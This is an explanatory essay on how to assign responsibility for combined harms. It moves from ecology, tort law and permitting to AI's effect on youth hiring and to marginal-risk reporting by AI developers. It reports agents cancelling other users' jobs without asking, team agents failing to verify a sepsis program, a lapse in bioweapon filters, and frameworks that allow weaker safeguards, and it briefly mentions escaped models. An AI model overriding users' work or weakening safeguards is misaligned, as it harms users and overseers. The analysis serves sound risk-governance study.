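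The US evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but it doesn't justify treating the 19% as AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive, not causal. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations relative to the US economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

### Controls that also use AI

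Assessors can easily find a river with no mine to compare with a mined one, but almost no occupation is still free of AI. According to Statistics Canada figures reported in HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*, 14.2% of workers in low-exposure occupations such as the skilled trades had used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026. The share was 53.8% among highly exposed workers whose jobs AI tends to complement, such as doctors and engineers.

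Suppose the true effect of AI on youth hiring is −10 in exposed occupations and −4 in the lightly exposed occupations that serve as the control. Comparing the two groups gives −10 − (−4) = −6, so even a study with perfect data and unlimited statistical power would understate the effect in exposed occupations by 40%.

The error can grow as AI spreads. If the effects are −12 and −8 a few years later, the formula gives −4. The measured effect has shrunk by a third even though the harm in both groups has increased, so someone who tracked only the published figure would conclude that the problem was getting smaller.

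The same problem arises when comparing firms. Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026. Bergeaud and colleagues compare intensive users with other firms, many of which are probably lighter users. Their comparison can show whether intensive use changes employment more than lighter use does, but not what French employment would be without AI.

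A contaminated control can also exaggerate an effect. If graduates who can't find a programming job go to work in shops, employment in shops rises, and the formula counts that increase as an additional loss in programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether workers had become more likely to switch between exposure groups and found no meaningful change. That check would not include graduates who had hoped to become programmers but took shop jobs straight after university, because they never switched.

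Demand can shift in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on freelancers that found that after ChatGPT's release, demand for writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. A researcher who used those programmers as the control for writers would count the rise in demand for programmers as part of the writers' losses.

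Measuring how much each group uses AI partly solves this problem. Suppose half the workers in the exposed occupations use AI and a fifth of those in the control occupations do. The formula gives a difference of −6. Use differs by 30 percentage points, so the effect is −0.2 per point. Multiplying that by 50, the percentage of workers in the exposed occupations who use AI, gives the true effect of −10. This works only if the effect is proportional to use, which is doubtful. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve, before anyone there uses it much. The adjustment would still be better than assuming that nobody in the control occupations uses AI.

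### From AI as a whole to one developer

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can learn from these studies what effect its own models had. An occupation's exposure score measures how much of its work a language model could help with, but not which company's model people use. Competing models also came out within months of each other, and many firms use several.

A staggered release could help separate a model's effect from background change. If an AI developer released a model in some regions six months before others, researchers could use the later regions as a control until the model arrived there. The closest large study compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025, using text analysis to identify the adopters. Brynjolfsson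 and colleagues describe Hosseini and Lichtinger's result as a decline in entry to junior roles.

Firms choose whether and when to adopt AI, however, and a firm that already wants fewer junior staff has more reason to adopt it. A release date set by the developer would avoid some of this problem, as long as the developer didn't pick the regions where it expected the best results. Six months may also be too short for hiring plans to change.

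Random assignment deals directly with the problem of choice. Nobody can assign mines to valleys at random, but a software developer can give a new feature to a random half of its customers. In the four-week chatbot study that Li and colleagues cite, the experimenters assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so only the finding about type is free of this problem.

An experiment on jobs would have to assign whole firms to have the AI feature or not, because one person's access affects their colleagues' work. Detecting a 2-percentage-point effect on annual hiring rates with 80% power would take about 1,600 firms with the feature and 1,600 without, if those rates typically vary by 20 percentage points between firms. A large AI developer has enough business customers for this, but keeping a useful product from half of them for a year would be expensive, and those customers would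 probably object.

Developers also hold logs of how people use their models, which researchers can link to outcomes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this by occupation, using Anthropic's published data on Claude. Anthropic classifies conversations as automation, where Claude does the task for the user, or augmentation, where it helps the user do it. For workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The association weakened steadily with age. For workers aged 41 to 49, the same increase in augmentation was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher.

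This pattern is hard to explain with interest rates, and it is probably the best evidence so far that AI is involved. But it doesn't isolate Claude's effect, even though the logs are Claude's, because occupations that use Claude to automate work probably use ChatGPT for the same purpose. The logs therefore act as a sample of AI use in general. To isolate one developer's effect, researchers would need logs from several developers, linked to the hiring records of the same firms, and an event that changed the use of one model but not the others.

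Even a randomized experiment might understate one developer's contribution to a combined effect. Suppose an experiment withholds a developer's model from a random half of employers, and nearly all the employers in that half switch to a competitor's model. Hiring would be almost the same in both halves, and the developer could correctly report that its model made almost no difference. Every other developer could run the same experiment and get the same result, even if all the models together had cut hiring by 10%.

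## Dividing responsibility when effects combine

Each of those developers' reports would be accurate, but together they would account for almost none of the 10% fall in hiring. Studying sources one at a time can also overstate the total, depending on how the sources combine.

Suppose that, acting alone, heat from a power plant would kill 10 trout a year and sewage would kill 20. The effects are additive if heat and sewage together kill 30. They are synergistic if the two kill more than 30, perhaps because both reduce the oxygen in the water. They are antagonistic if the two kill fewer than 30, perhaps because some of the weakest fish would die from either.

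| Type of effect | Deaths from both | Saved by removing heat | Saved by removing sewage | Sum of the two savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Synergistic | 50 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Antagonistic | 22 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

If one assessor correctly compares deaths with and without the heat, and another does the same for the sewage, their results add up to the true total only in the additive case. In the synergistic case their results add up to 70 deaths when only 50 fish died, because 20 of the deaths required both causes and both assessors count them. In the antagonistic case the total is 14 when 22 fish died, because eight would have died from either cause alone and neither assessor counts them.

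How much a remedy helps also depends on how the effects combine. Cooling the water saves 30 fish in the synergistic case but only 2 in the antagonistic one.

Adding the separate effects sometimes gives the wrong baseline for judging a combined effect. If heat alone kills 60% of the fish and sewage alone kills 50%, the sum is an impossible 110%. Ecologists may instead multiply the survival rates, which gives 40% × 50% = 20% survival, or 80% deaths. If 85% of the fish actually die, the effect is synergistic relative to the multiplicative baseline of 80% but antagonistic relative to the additive baseline of 110%.

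### How often effects simply add up

In ecology, a stressor is anything that disturbs a species or ecosystem, such as heat or a toxin. For the best-known count of how stressors combine, *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems*, Crain, Kroeker and Halpern (2008) collected 171 studies that exposed marine life to two or more stressors. The combined effect was additive in 26% of the studies, synergistic in 36% and antagonistic in 38%. Adding a third stressor changed the interaction in two thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergies. Since marine life almost always faces more than two stressors, they suggested that synergies may be quite common in nature.

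Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, reclassified the same data as 31% synergistic and 43% antagonistic, with the additive share unchanged. They disagreed with Crain and her co-authors about how to classify stressors that push in opposite directions. Suppose one stressor changes a fish population by +1, another by −1, and the two together by −0.5. Crain and her co-authors would call this synergistic, because the result is worse than the sum of the separate effects, which is 0. Piggott and colleagues call it antagonistic, because the result is milder than the harmful stressor's effect alone.

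More recent studies have mostly found fewer synergies. *Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions* reports that combined effects largely matched predictions from single stressors. For ecosystem functions, 3% of combinations were synergistic and 14% were antagonistic. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,129 records of wild vertebrate populations instead of experiments. Depending on the threat, 78% to 89% of combinations were additive. The rest were antagonistic, although a separate analysis of amphibians found synergies.

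Some of these "additive" results probably reflect a lack of data. Researchers usually classify an effect as additive unless they can show that it isn't, so small studies tend to find additive effects, just as the four-survey trout study tended to find "no significant effect". In *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions*, Burgess, Jackson and Murrell (2022) calculated that an experiment with four replicates per treatment can detect only very large interactions, of about two standard deviations or more. They suspect that most experiments need 20 or more replicates, but fewer than 1% of the freshwater experiments in one collection had more than eight. The wildlife data are similarly weak. For populations facing both pollution and invasive species, Capdevila and colleagues estimate a change of −10% a year, with a 95% interval from −67% to +134%.

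Synergy was the most common result in *Quantifying synergistic interactions* (Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg, 2023), which looked at 1,064 combinations of a chemical and a parasite in insects and other arthropods. Synergy was more frequent in studies where over 10% of the untreated animals died, so some of it may come from how people ran the experiments.

The type of interaction between two stressors can change as they get stronger. A few degrees of warming may do little to a fish in cool water but kill one already near its heat limit. *Reconciling Variability in Multiple Stressor Effects Using Environmental Performance Curves* finds that small changes along these curves can produce large shifts in how two stressors interact. Most experiments cover only a small part of the range of conditions. *Studying interactions among anthropogenic stressors in freshwater ecosystems* (Orr, Macaulay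 and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,396 experiments, of which 79% took place in laboratories and 40% lasted less than a week.

An assessor therefore can't look up a standard percentage and apply it to a new river. Adding the effects is a reasonable first guess where nobody has tested the combination, but it is dangerous if the river may be near a threshold.

### What a map assumes when it adds scores

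Many assessments add the effects anyway. *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects* (Murray, Dunham and colleagues, 2025) found that about three quarters of the 30 marine assessments it examined considered only additive interactions.

The model for many of these is the world map in *A Global Map of Human Impact on Marine Ecosystems* (Halpern, Walbridge and colleagues, 2008). It divides the ocean into squares of 1 km² and gives each square a score:

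I = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢ × Eⱼ × μᵢⱼ

Dᵢ is the intensity of human pressure i, such as fishing, on a logarithmic scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. Eⱼ is 1 if ecosystem j is present in the square and 0 if it isn't. The weight μᵢⱼ, from 0 to 4, comes from expert judgement of how badly pressure i affects ecosystem j. The map covers 17 pressures and 20 ecosystems.

Suppose a square contains only coral reef. Fishing has an intensity of 0.5 and a weight of 3, so it adds 1.5 to the score. Warming has an intensity of 0.8 and a weight of 2, so it adds 1.6, for a total of 3.1. Ending the fishing would lower the score by 1.5 however warm the water was. The formula assumes that fishing does the same damage to a healthy reef as to one that is already bleaching, and that there is no point at which the reef collapses.

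The paper acknowledges that some pressures may be synergistic. The map's scores explained 63% of the variation in independent estimates of coral reef condition across 16 regions. This is good enough for comparing one sea with another, but it is weaker support for claiming that a fishing fleet caused 1.5 ÷ 3.1 = 48% of the damage to a particular reef.

In a newer map, *Cumulative impacts to global marine ecosystems projected to more than double* (Halpern, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) projects that impacts will rise 2.2 to 2.6 times by about 2050. Near a threshold, doubling the pressure could do far more than double the damage.

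Responsibility is easy to divide when effects simply add up, because each source does the same amount of damage regardless of which came first or which others are present. When a source's damage does depend on these things, people disagree about how much of the total to assign to it.

### Two projects and a dead stream

Suppose the fish in a stream survive until people take more than 70% of its flow. One project takes 40% and a second takes 35%. The fish would survive either project alone, but together the projects take 75%, and the fish die. An assessor who excludes every project that has no effect on its own would exclude both.

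There are at least four ways to assign the blame. The table also shows what happens when a third user arrives last and takes another 10%.

| Rule | Two projects (40%, 35%) | Three users (40%, 35%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" test | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| Order of arrival | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Share of the water taken | 53%, 47% | 47%, 41%, 12% |
| Shapley value | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 0% |

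Lawyers use the "but for" test to decide whether someone caused a harm. They ask whether the harm would have happened without that person's conduct, which is a with-and-without comparison. The fish would have lived if either project had been stopped, so under this test each project is fully responsible. That is useful to a government that wants to save the fish, because stopping either project would be enough. But the test can't be used to divide the bill for restocking the stream, because each project's share would be 100%, for a total of 200%.

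Blaming the latest arrival fits the way permits work. It is fair to blame the second company for taking 35 points of flow when it could have known that the stream had only 30 to spare. As a general rule, however, this approach frees the biggest user of all responsibility if it came early enough, and it gives companies a reason to hurry to arrive before others.

Dividing responsibility in proportion to the water each user takes requires only a meter on each pipe, and it gives everyone a reason to take less. But it assigns 12% of the responsibility to the third user, although the fish were already dead when that user arrived. It is also hard to apply to different kinds of effects, because there is no obvious common unit for comparing a degree of heat with a tonne of sewage.

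The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages over every order in which the users could have arrived. In each order, a user is responsible for the harm that its own arrival adds. For user i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of users, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include user i. The term v(S) is the harm that group S would do on its own, and |S| is the number of users in it. The fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

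Two projects can arrive in two orders, and whichever comes second kills the fish. Each project comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the blame. Adding a third user makes six orders. In all six, the fish die when the second of the two big projects arrives, so the third user gets none of the blame.

The method also handles partial harm. In the synergistic trout example, heat adds 10 deaths if it comes first and 50 − 20 = 30 if it comes second, for an average of 20. Sewage adds 20 deaths if it comes first and 50 − 10 = 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. The two averages add up to the 50 fish that died.

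This looks like the fairest of the four rules, but a user's share can change abruptly because of somebody else's decision. Suppose the second project had taken 25% of the flow instead of 35%. The three users together would take 75%, which would still kill the fish, but no two of them would take enough to do so. The third user's Shapley share would jump from zero to a third, although it would still take only 10% of the flow. Its share by volume would rise only from 12% to 13%. Dividing by volume is cruder, but it may be better for a charge that people have to budget for.

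### When no single source made a difference

The "but for" test fails completely when there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm. Suppose exposure to asbestos at any two mines is enough to cause a disease, and a miner with the disease worked at five. (Real asbestos diseases don't have such a neat threshold.) Without the first mine, he would still have had four exposures and fallen ill. The same is true of the other four mines, so under the test, none of the five caused the disease.

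If he had worked at only two mines, each would be fully responsible under the test, but because he was also exposed at three others, none of them is. The Shapley value assigns each mine 20% of the responsibility, because the second exposure always causes the disease and each mine comes second in a fifth of the possible orders.

Courts have found ways round this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, gives the example of three people who independently lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff. Any two would have been enough. The *Restatement* treats all three as causes, even though none was necessary.

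The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021). Businesses that were insured against losses from disease near their premises claimed for losses caused by the government's COVID-19 restrictions. The insurers replied that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the few local cases. The court compared the situation to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. It held that every case of the disease was an equally effective cause of the restrictions. The ruling was about insurance contracts, so it doesn't automatically apply to people who cause injuries.

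In real asbestos cases the difficulty is usually a lack of evidence. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Doctors couldn't tell which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords allowed claims against any employer that had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can claim the full compensation from any one of the employers, who then divide the cost among themselves. This protects victims whose other employers have gone bankrupt.

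The Supreme Court of Canada keeps the "but for" test as its normal rule. In *Clements v Clements* (2012), it allowed an exception where the harm would not have happened but for the negligence of two or more parties taken together, and the victim can't show which of them caused it because each can blame another. Applying the test to the group would solve the problem of the five mines, because the miner would be healthy if none of them had exposed him.

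In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court had to decide how to divide damages as well as how to establish causation. Women said that a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy had given them cancer, but they couldn't identify which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each liable in proportion to its own share. This is similar to dividing responsibility in the stream example by share of water, except that the court used share of sales.

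The maintainers of curl could easily be in the miner's position. Suppose they can handle five vulnerability reports a day, and three companies each send three a day. If any one company stopped, the team would still get six, one more than it can handle. Each company can truthfully claim that its reports made no difference to whether the team was overloaded.

### Harm that belongs to no single AI agent

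Teams of AI agents have the same problem on a smaller scale, with the advantage that researchers can run them again and again.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a manager and eight coding agents, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

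The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh the number of views against misinformation. Teams did worse by 3 to 17 points, and this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

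The gap on the sepsis task arose mostly because nobody checked the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely to run it on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three lapses statistically account for 84% of the gap. An AI model identified the lapses from the agents' transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. On the recommender task, the lapses consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

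It is hard to say which coding agent was to blame, because the answer depends on what each one is compared with. Each had done its own module as instructed. If the manager had replaced one coder with another that behaved the same way, the program would presumably have missed just as many patients, so no coder made a difference by that comparison. But each coder could also run the program and edit the shared files. If any one of them had tested the whole program and repaired it, more patients would have been treated. Every coder is therefore fully responsible when compared with an agent that looks beyond its assigned job.

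Srinivasan and colleagues avoided the question of how to divide responsibility by making one agent responsible beforehand. They had the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and write a safety specification for everyone. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and did the same for all but one model on the recommender task. Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat was unreliable. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

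Those agents had a common employer, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, and group orders or bookings. In each, they compared a team with one agent per user to a single agent that coordinated for everybody.

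In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers' agents had a combined demand of 288 million tokens (units of text that a model generates) against a budget of 100 million. If their demands were equal, each would need 72 million, so one agent alone would fit within the budget but any two would exceed it. This is the same structure as the asbestos example. Across all the computing scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64%. In teams of 16, many agents never did anything.

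How an agent treated the others was also a poor guide to the group's result. Some models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Groups usually did better in the runs where this happened, probably because an agent was finally setting priorities. An assessor who judged each agent by this behaviour would have blamed the agents that were helping the group.

Teams didn't always do worse, however. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. After the researchers gave every agent clearer instructions about urgent bookings, the teams reached 95.3%. In the group orders, a request usually reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. When a rule blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously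 failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. In cases like these, it makes more sense to hold the operator of the clinic's system or the ordering platform responsible than to divide responsibility among the agents.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a group's result can't be inferred from how its members behave individually. Groups of nine agents chose between shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt included a number, which was the same for the whole group in one condition and different for every agent in the other. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall, grouped differently, so testing the agents one by one would have shown no difference between the conditions. With the model Sol, agents asked for the most popular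 resource almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But nine of the 24 groups with different numbers finished all eight jobs, while none of the groups with the same number did.

Models can also be more harmful in combination than any of them is alone when somebody sets out to misuse them.

### What each rule needs to know

All four rules depend on knowing something about the joint outcome, and some need much more than others.

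| Rule | What the assessor needs to know | Applied to AI and youth hiring |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" test | The outcome without one source and with all the others | Hiring if one developer's models disappeared and customers could switch |
| Order of arrival | The order, and the outcome before and after the last source | Hiring just before and after the latest model, though models change every few months |
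| Share | That the sources caused the harm together, and how much each contributed in a common unit | Each developer's share of relevant use |
| Shapley value | The outcome for every possible combination of sources | Hiring under every possible combination of developers |

The number of outcomes needed to calculate a Shapley value grows quickly, because n sources have 2ⁿ combinations. The three users of the stream have eight, and a biologist who knows the 70% threshold can quickly work out the outcome of each. A team of nine agents has 512. Running each combination 30 times would take about 15,000 runs per model and task, which is expensive but possible. Five AI developers have only 32 combinations, but only one has occurred in the labour market, the one in which all five are selling their models, and nobody can run the other 31.

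The effects of pairs don't reliably predict the effects of larger combinations either. *Meta-analysis of three-stressor combinations on population-level fitness* (2022) reanalysed 142 cases in which three stressors acted on a population, and found sizeable effects that come from the three together. Knowing how the effects of any two developers' models combine might therefore be of little help in predicting the combined effect of all five developers' models.

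For AI, an assessor will rarely know enough to divide responsibility by anything other than each developer's share of use. The most defensible approach is probably to combine what the Canadian and Californian courts suggest. The assessor would first ask whether the harm would have happened without any of the models, which is closest to what the hiring studies were designed to measure. If it would not have, the assessor would divide responsibility among the developers in proportion to their shares of the relevant use.

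Even this needs a sensible unit and data that the developers hold and mostly don't publish. Total use would be the wrong measure, because an hour spent on homework has nothing to do with whether a firm hires a junior programmer. The rule would also be unfair to a developer that had tried to avoid the harm. It could let a developer pay less if it can prove that its models did less damage per hour of use, which would give companies a reason to collect the evidence that assessors lack.

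## Judging small contributions, from permits to "marginal risk"

A developer with 2% of the relevant use might accept that figure but argue that it is too small to worry about. Proponents of mines and factories have long argued the same way, and the percentage they get depends heavily on the total they divide by.

The mine would take 3 units of caribou habitat. Without the mine, the region would have 50 units in ten years, and biologists think the herd needs 48.

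| The mine's 3 units as a share of | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the caribou habitat in the province (an invented figure) | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| The region's habitat in 1980 | 100 | 3% |
| The region's habitat in year ten without the mine | 50 | 6% |
| What the region can still lose before the herd has too little | 2 | 150% |

All four percentages are correct, and a proponent will prefer the first. The government can see only from the last one that the mine would leave the herd with too little habitat. To calculate it, someone has to find out how much habitat the herd needs.

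Some harms have no such threshold. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet a little more, but any single coal mine accounts for a tiny share of global emissions. For a mine whose coal releases 38 million tonnes over 16 years, that share is roughly 0.005% of the world's emissions in that time. The total damage is more informative than the share. If each tonne does $50 of damage, the mine's coal does $1.9 billion of damage.

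### Cut-offs in air pollution permits

Regulators sometimes decide in advance what is too small to matter. Under the US Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build a large factory where the air meets national standards must show that its emissions won't cause or contribute to a violation. A full assessment requires a cumulative computer model, which covers the new factory, nearby pollution sources and background pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets the company model the new factory alone first. If the predicted increase in pollution is below a "significant impact level", the company can usually skip the cumulative model.

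In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual standard for fine particles to 9 micrograms per cubic metre and recommended a significant impact level of 0.13. Suppose a town's air is at 8.7, and three companies each plan a factory that would add 0.12. Each factory's contribution is below the significant impact level, but together they would raise the town's level to 9.06, which exceeds the standard.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the EPA's 2010 rules on these levels. By the time the D.C. Circuit decided *Sierra Club v. EPA* in 2013, the agency had conceded that part of the rules went too far, because it automatically exempted small sources even where pollution was so close to the limit that a small addition would exceed it. The court struck that part down. In 2018 the EPA issued new levels as guidance, which left permitting authorities free to demand the full analysis. The Sierra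 Club sued again, but in 2020 the court dismissed the case because the guidance was not a final decision that it could review.

The EPA derived the 2018 levels from how much measured air quality varies by chance. An increase smaller than that is hard to detect at a monitor but may still do harm, just as the mine in the four-survey trout study could kill fish without producing a "significant" result.

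Some cut-off is still necessary, because modelling a whole region for every small boiler would waste money. An authority can make the cut-off safer by also checking how much room is left under the pollution limit. The town has room for two of the factories but not for the third. The check works only if the authority adds each approved factory's expected pollution to the background figure before it considers the next one, because a monitor can't detect pollution from a factory that hasn't opened yet.

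### "Someone else would do it anyway"

A proponent can also concede that the harm is large and argue that refusing the project wouldn't prevent it. The US Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to mining companies, used this argument for four coal leases in Wyoming that covered about two billion tons of coal. The agency said refusing the leases would not change national carbon dioxide emissions, because power stations would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere.

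In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a federal appeals court called this assumption irrational because the agency had no evidence for it and it contradicted basic supply and demand. With less cheap coal on the market, the price would rise and some power stations would switch to other fuels. The court ordered the agency to redo its analysis but left the leases in force.

Suppose that when the price of coal rises by 1%, buyers use 0.5% less and other mines produce 1.5% more. If the government refuses a mine that would have supplied 4% of the market, the price rises by p% until lower demand and extra supply together fill the gap, so 0.5p + 1.5p = 4, and p = 2. Buyers use 1% less coal and other mines supply the remaining 3%, so the refusal reduces coal use by a quarter of what the mine would have produced. Other mines would replace all of the lost coal, as the agency assumed, only if buyers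 ignored the price entirely or those mines could expand without charging more.

An Australian judge went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). A company wanted to dig an open-cut mine in New South Wales for coal used in steelmaking, and argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy from another mine. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no proof that another mine would replace it. He also held that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical other project might cause it too. He refused permission, although the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were reason enough without its effects on the climate.

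Preston's second point would matter even if a company could prove perfect substitution. If every government approves its own mine because another government would approve one, all the mines go ahead, and each government can truthfully say that its decision made no difference. An estimate of what a refusal would achieve should account for substitution, but substitution is a poor reason to call the harm acceptable.

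### Marginal risk before and after AI

AI developers make similar arguments about marginal risk. Suppose a small team without specialist training has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen without AI, a 4% chance with the best models already on sale, and a 4.2% chance with a new model.

| What the developer reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 4.2 | 4.2% |
| Marginal risk, compared with a world before AI | 4.2 − 1 | 3.2 percentage points |
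| Marginal risk, compared with existing models | 4.2 − 4 | 0.2 percentage points |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) names the two baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used, so a reader who sees "low marginal risk" may not know whether it refers to the 3.2 points or the 0.2.

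The post-AI baseline moves with every release. The new model in the example is 5% riskier than the best existing one, since 4 × 1.05 = 4.2. Suppose nineteen more releases follow, each 5% riskier than the last.

| Release | Team's chance of success | Increase the developer reports | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.2% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 5th | 5.1% | 5% | 0.24 |
| 10th | 6.5% | 5% | 0.31 |
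| 15th | 8.3% | 5% | 0.40 |
| 20th | 10.6% | 5% | 0.51 |

After twenty releases, the risk is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times the starting risk, although no developer ever reported an increase of more than 5%. Five developers would reach that level in a year if each released four such models. The shifting baseline is a worse problem here than it was for the ten mines, which each took 5% of a shrinking habitat. Each model adds 5% of a risk that keeps growing, so the twentieth adds about two and a half times as much as the first.

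Real releases won't follow such a neat curve. Some models will be no more dangerous than their predecessors, and better safeguards could bring the risk down. If a developer reported both baselines, readers could see which of these was happening. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

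Even a single 5% increase may not be small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the figure is $200 billion a year, making the event 5% more likely (raising its annual chance from 1% to 1.05%) adds $10 billion a year in expected damages.

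### Competitors as the baseline

The most disputed version of marginal risk compares a developer's model with its competitors' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will handle severe risks from its models. At least six of the thirteen referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

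| Developer | Version reviewed | What it said about other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards in the same situation, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
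| Meta | February 2025 | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered the help a model gave beyond other available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considered the help a model gave beyond public research and existing tools |

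These clauses differ in strength. Microsoft's and Amazon's describe what the companies measure, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's allowed those companies to weaken protections. Meta's is the "but for" test from tort law, which has the same flaw here as in the case of the asbestos mines. If two developers each release a model that makes the same attack possible, the attack doesn't depend on either model, so neither counts as critical.

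Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to keep standards up. A principle in European transport regulation requires new systems to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An AI developer that uses a competitor clause instead compares itself with a less careful competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. The nearest precedent they found is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already have may add little risk, though those laboratories work under strict regulation.

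The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers compare their security (protection against theft and similar threats) with that of openly available models. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety.

### When weaker safeguards would leave the total unchanged

A developer that relies on a competitor clause has to show that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards to match would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can do this reliably.

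They point out that developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without being sure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic had disclosed. A company that can miss a gap like that in its own systems will have trouble grading a competitor's, especially since some safeguards are secret and others leave no trace in a model's answers. Mistakes are also likely to favour the developer making the judgement, because it saves money by concluding that its competitor is careless.

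Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under certain conditions, which depend on the type of risk.

| Type of risk | What has to be true | Why it may not be |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Bad actors know about the competitor's model | Its dangerous abilities may not be public, and people may try a better-known model first |
| Misuse | They can switch to it easily | An open model, for example, can take more hardware and skill to run |
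| Misuse | Two weakly protected models are no more useful than one | The models may have different strengths |
| Accidents, such as harmful health advice | The number of people exposed doesn't grow | The developer's own users are now exposed too |
| Loss of control | Another risky model doesn't add to the danger | Each model is another chance of failure, and escaped models might help each other |

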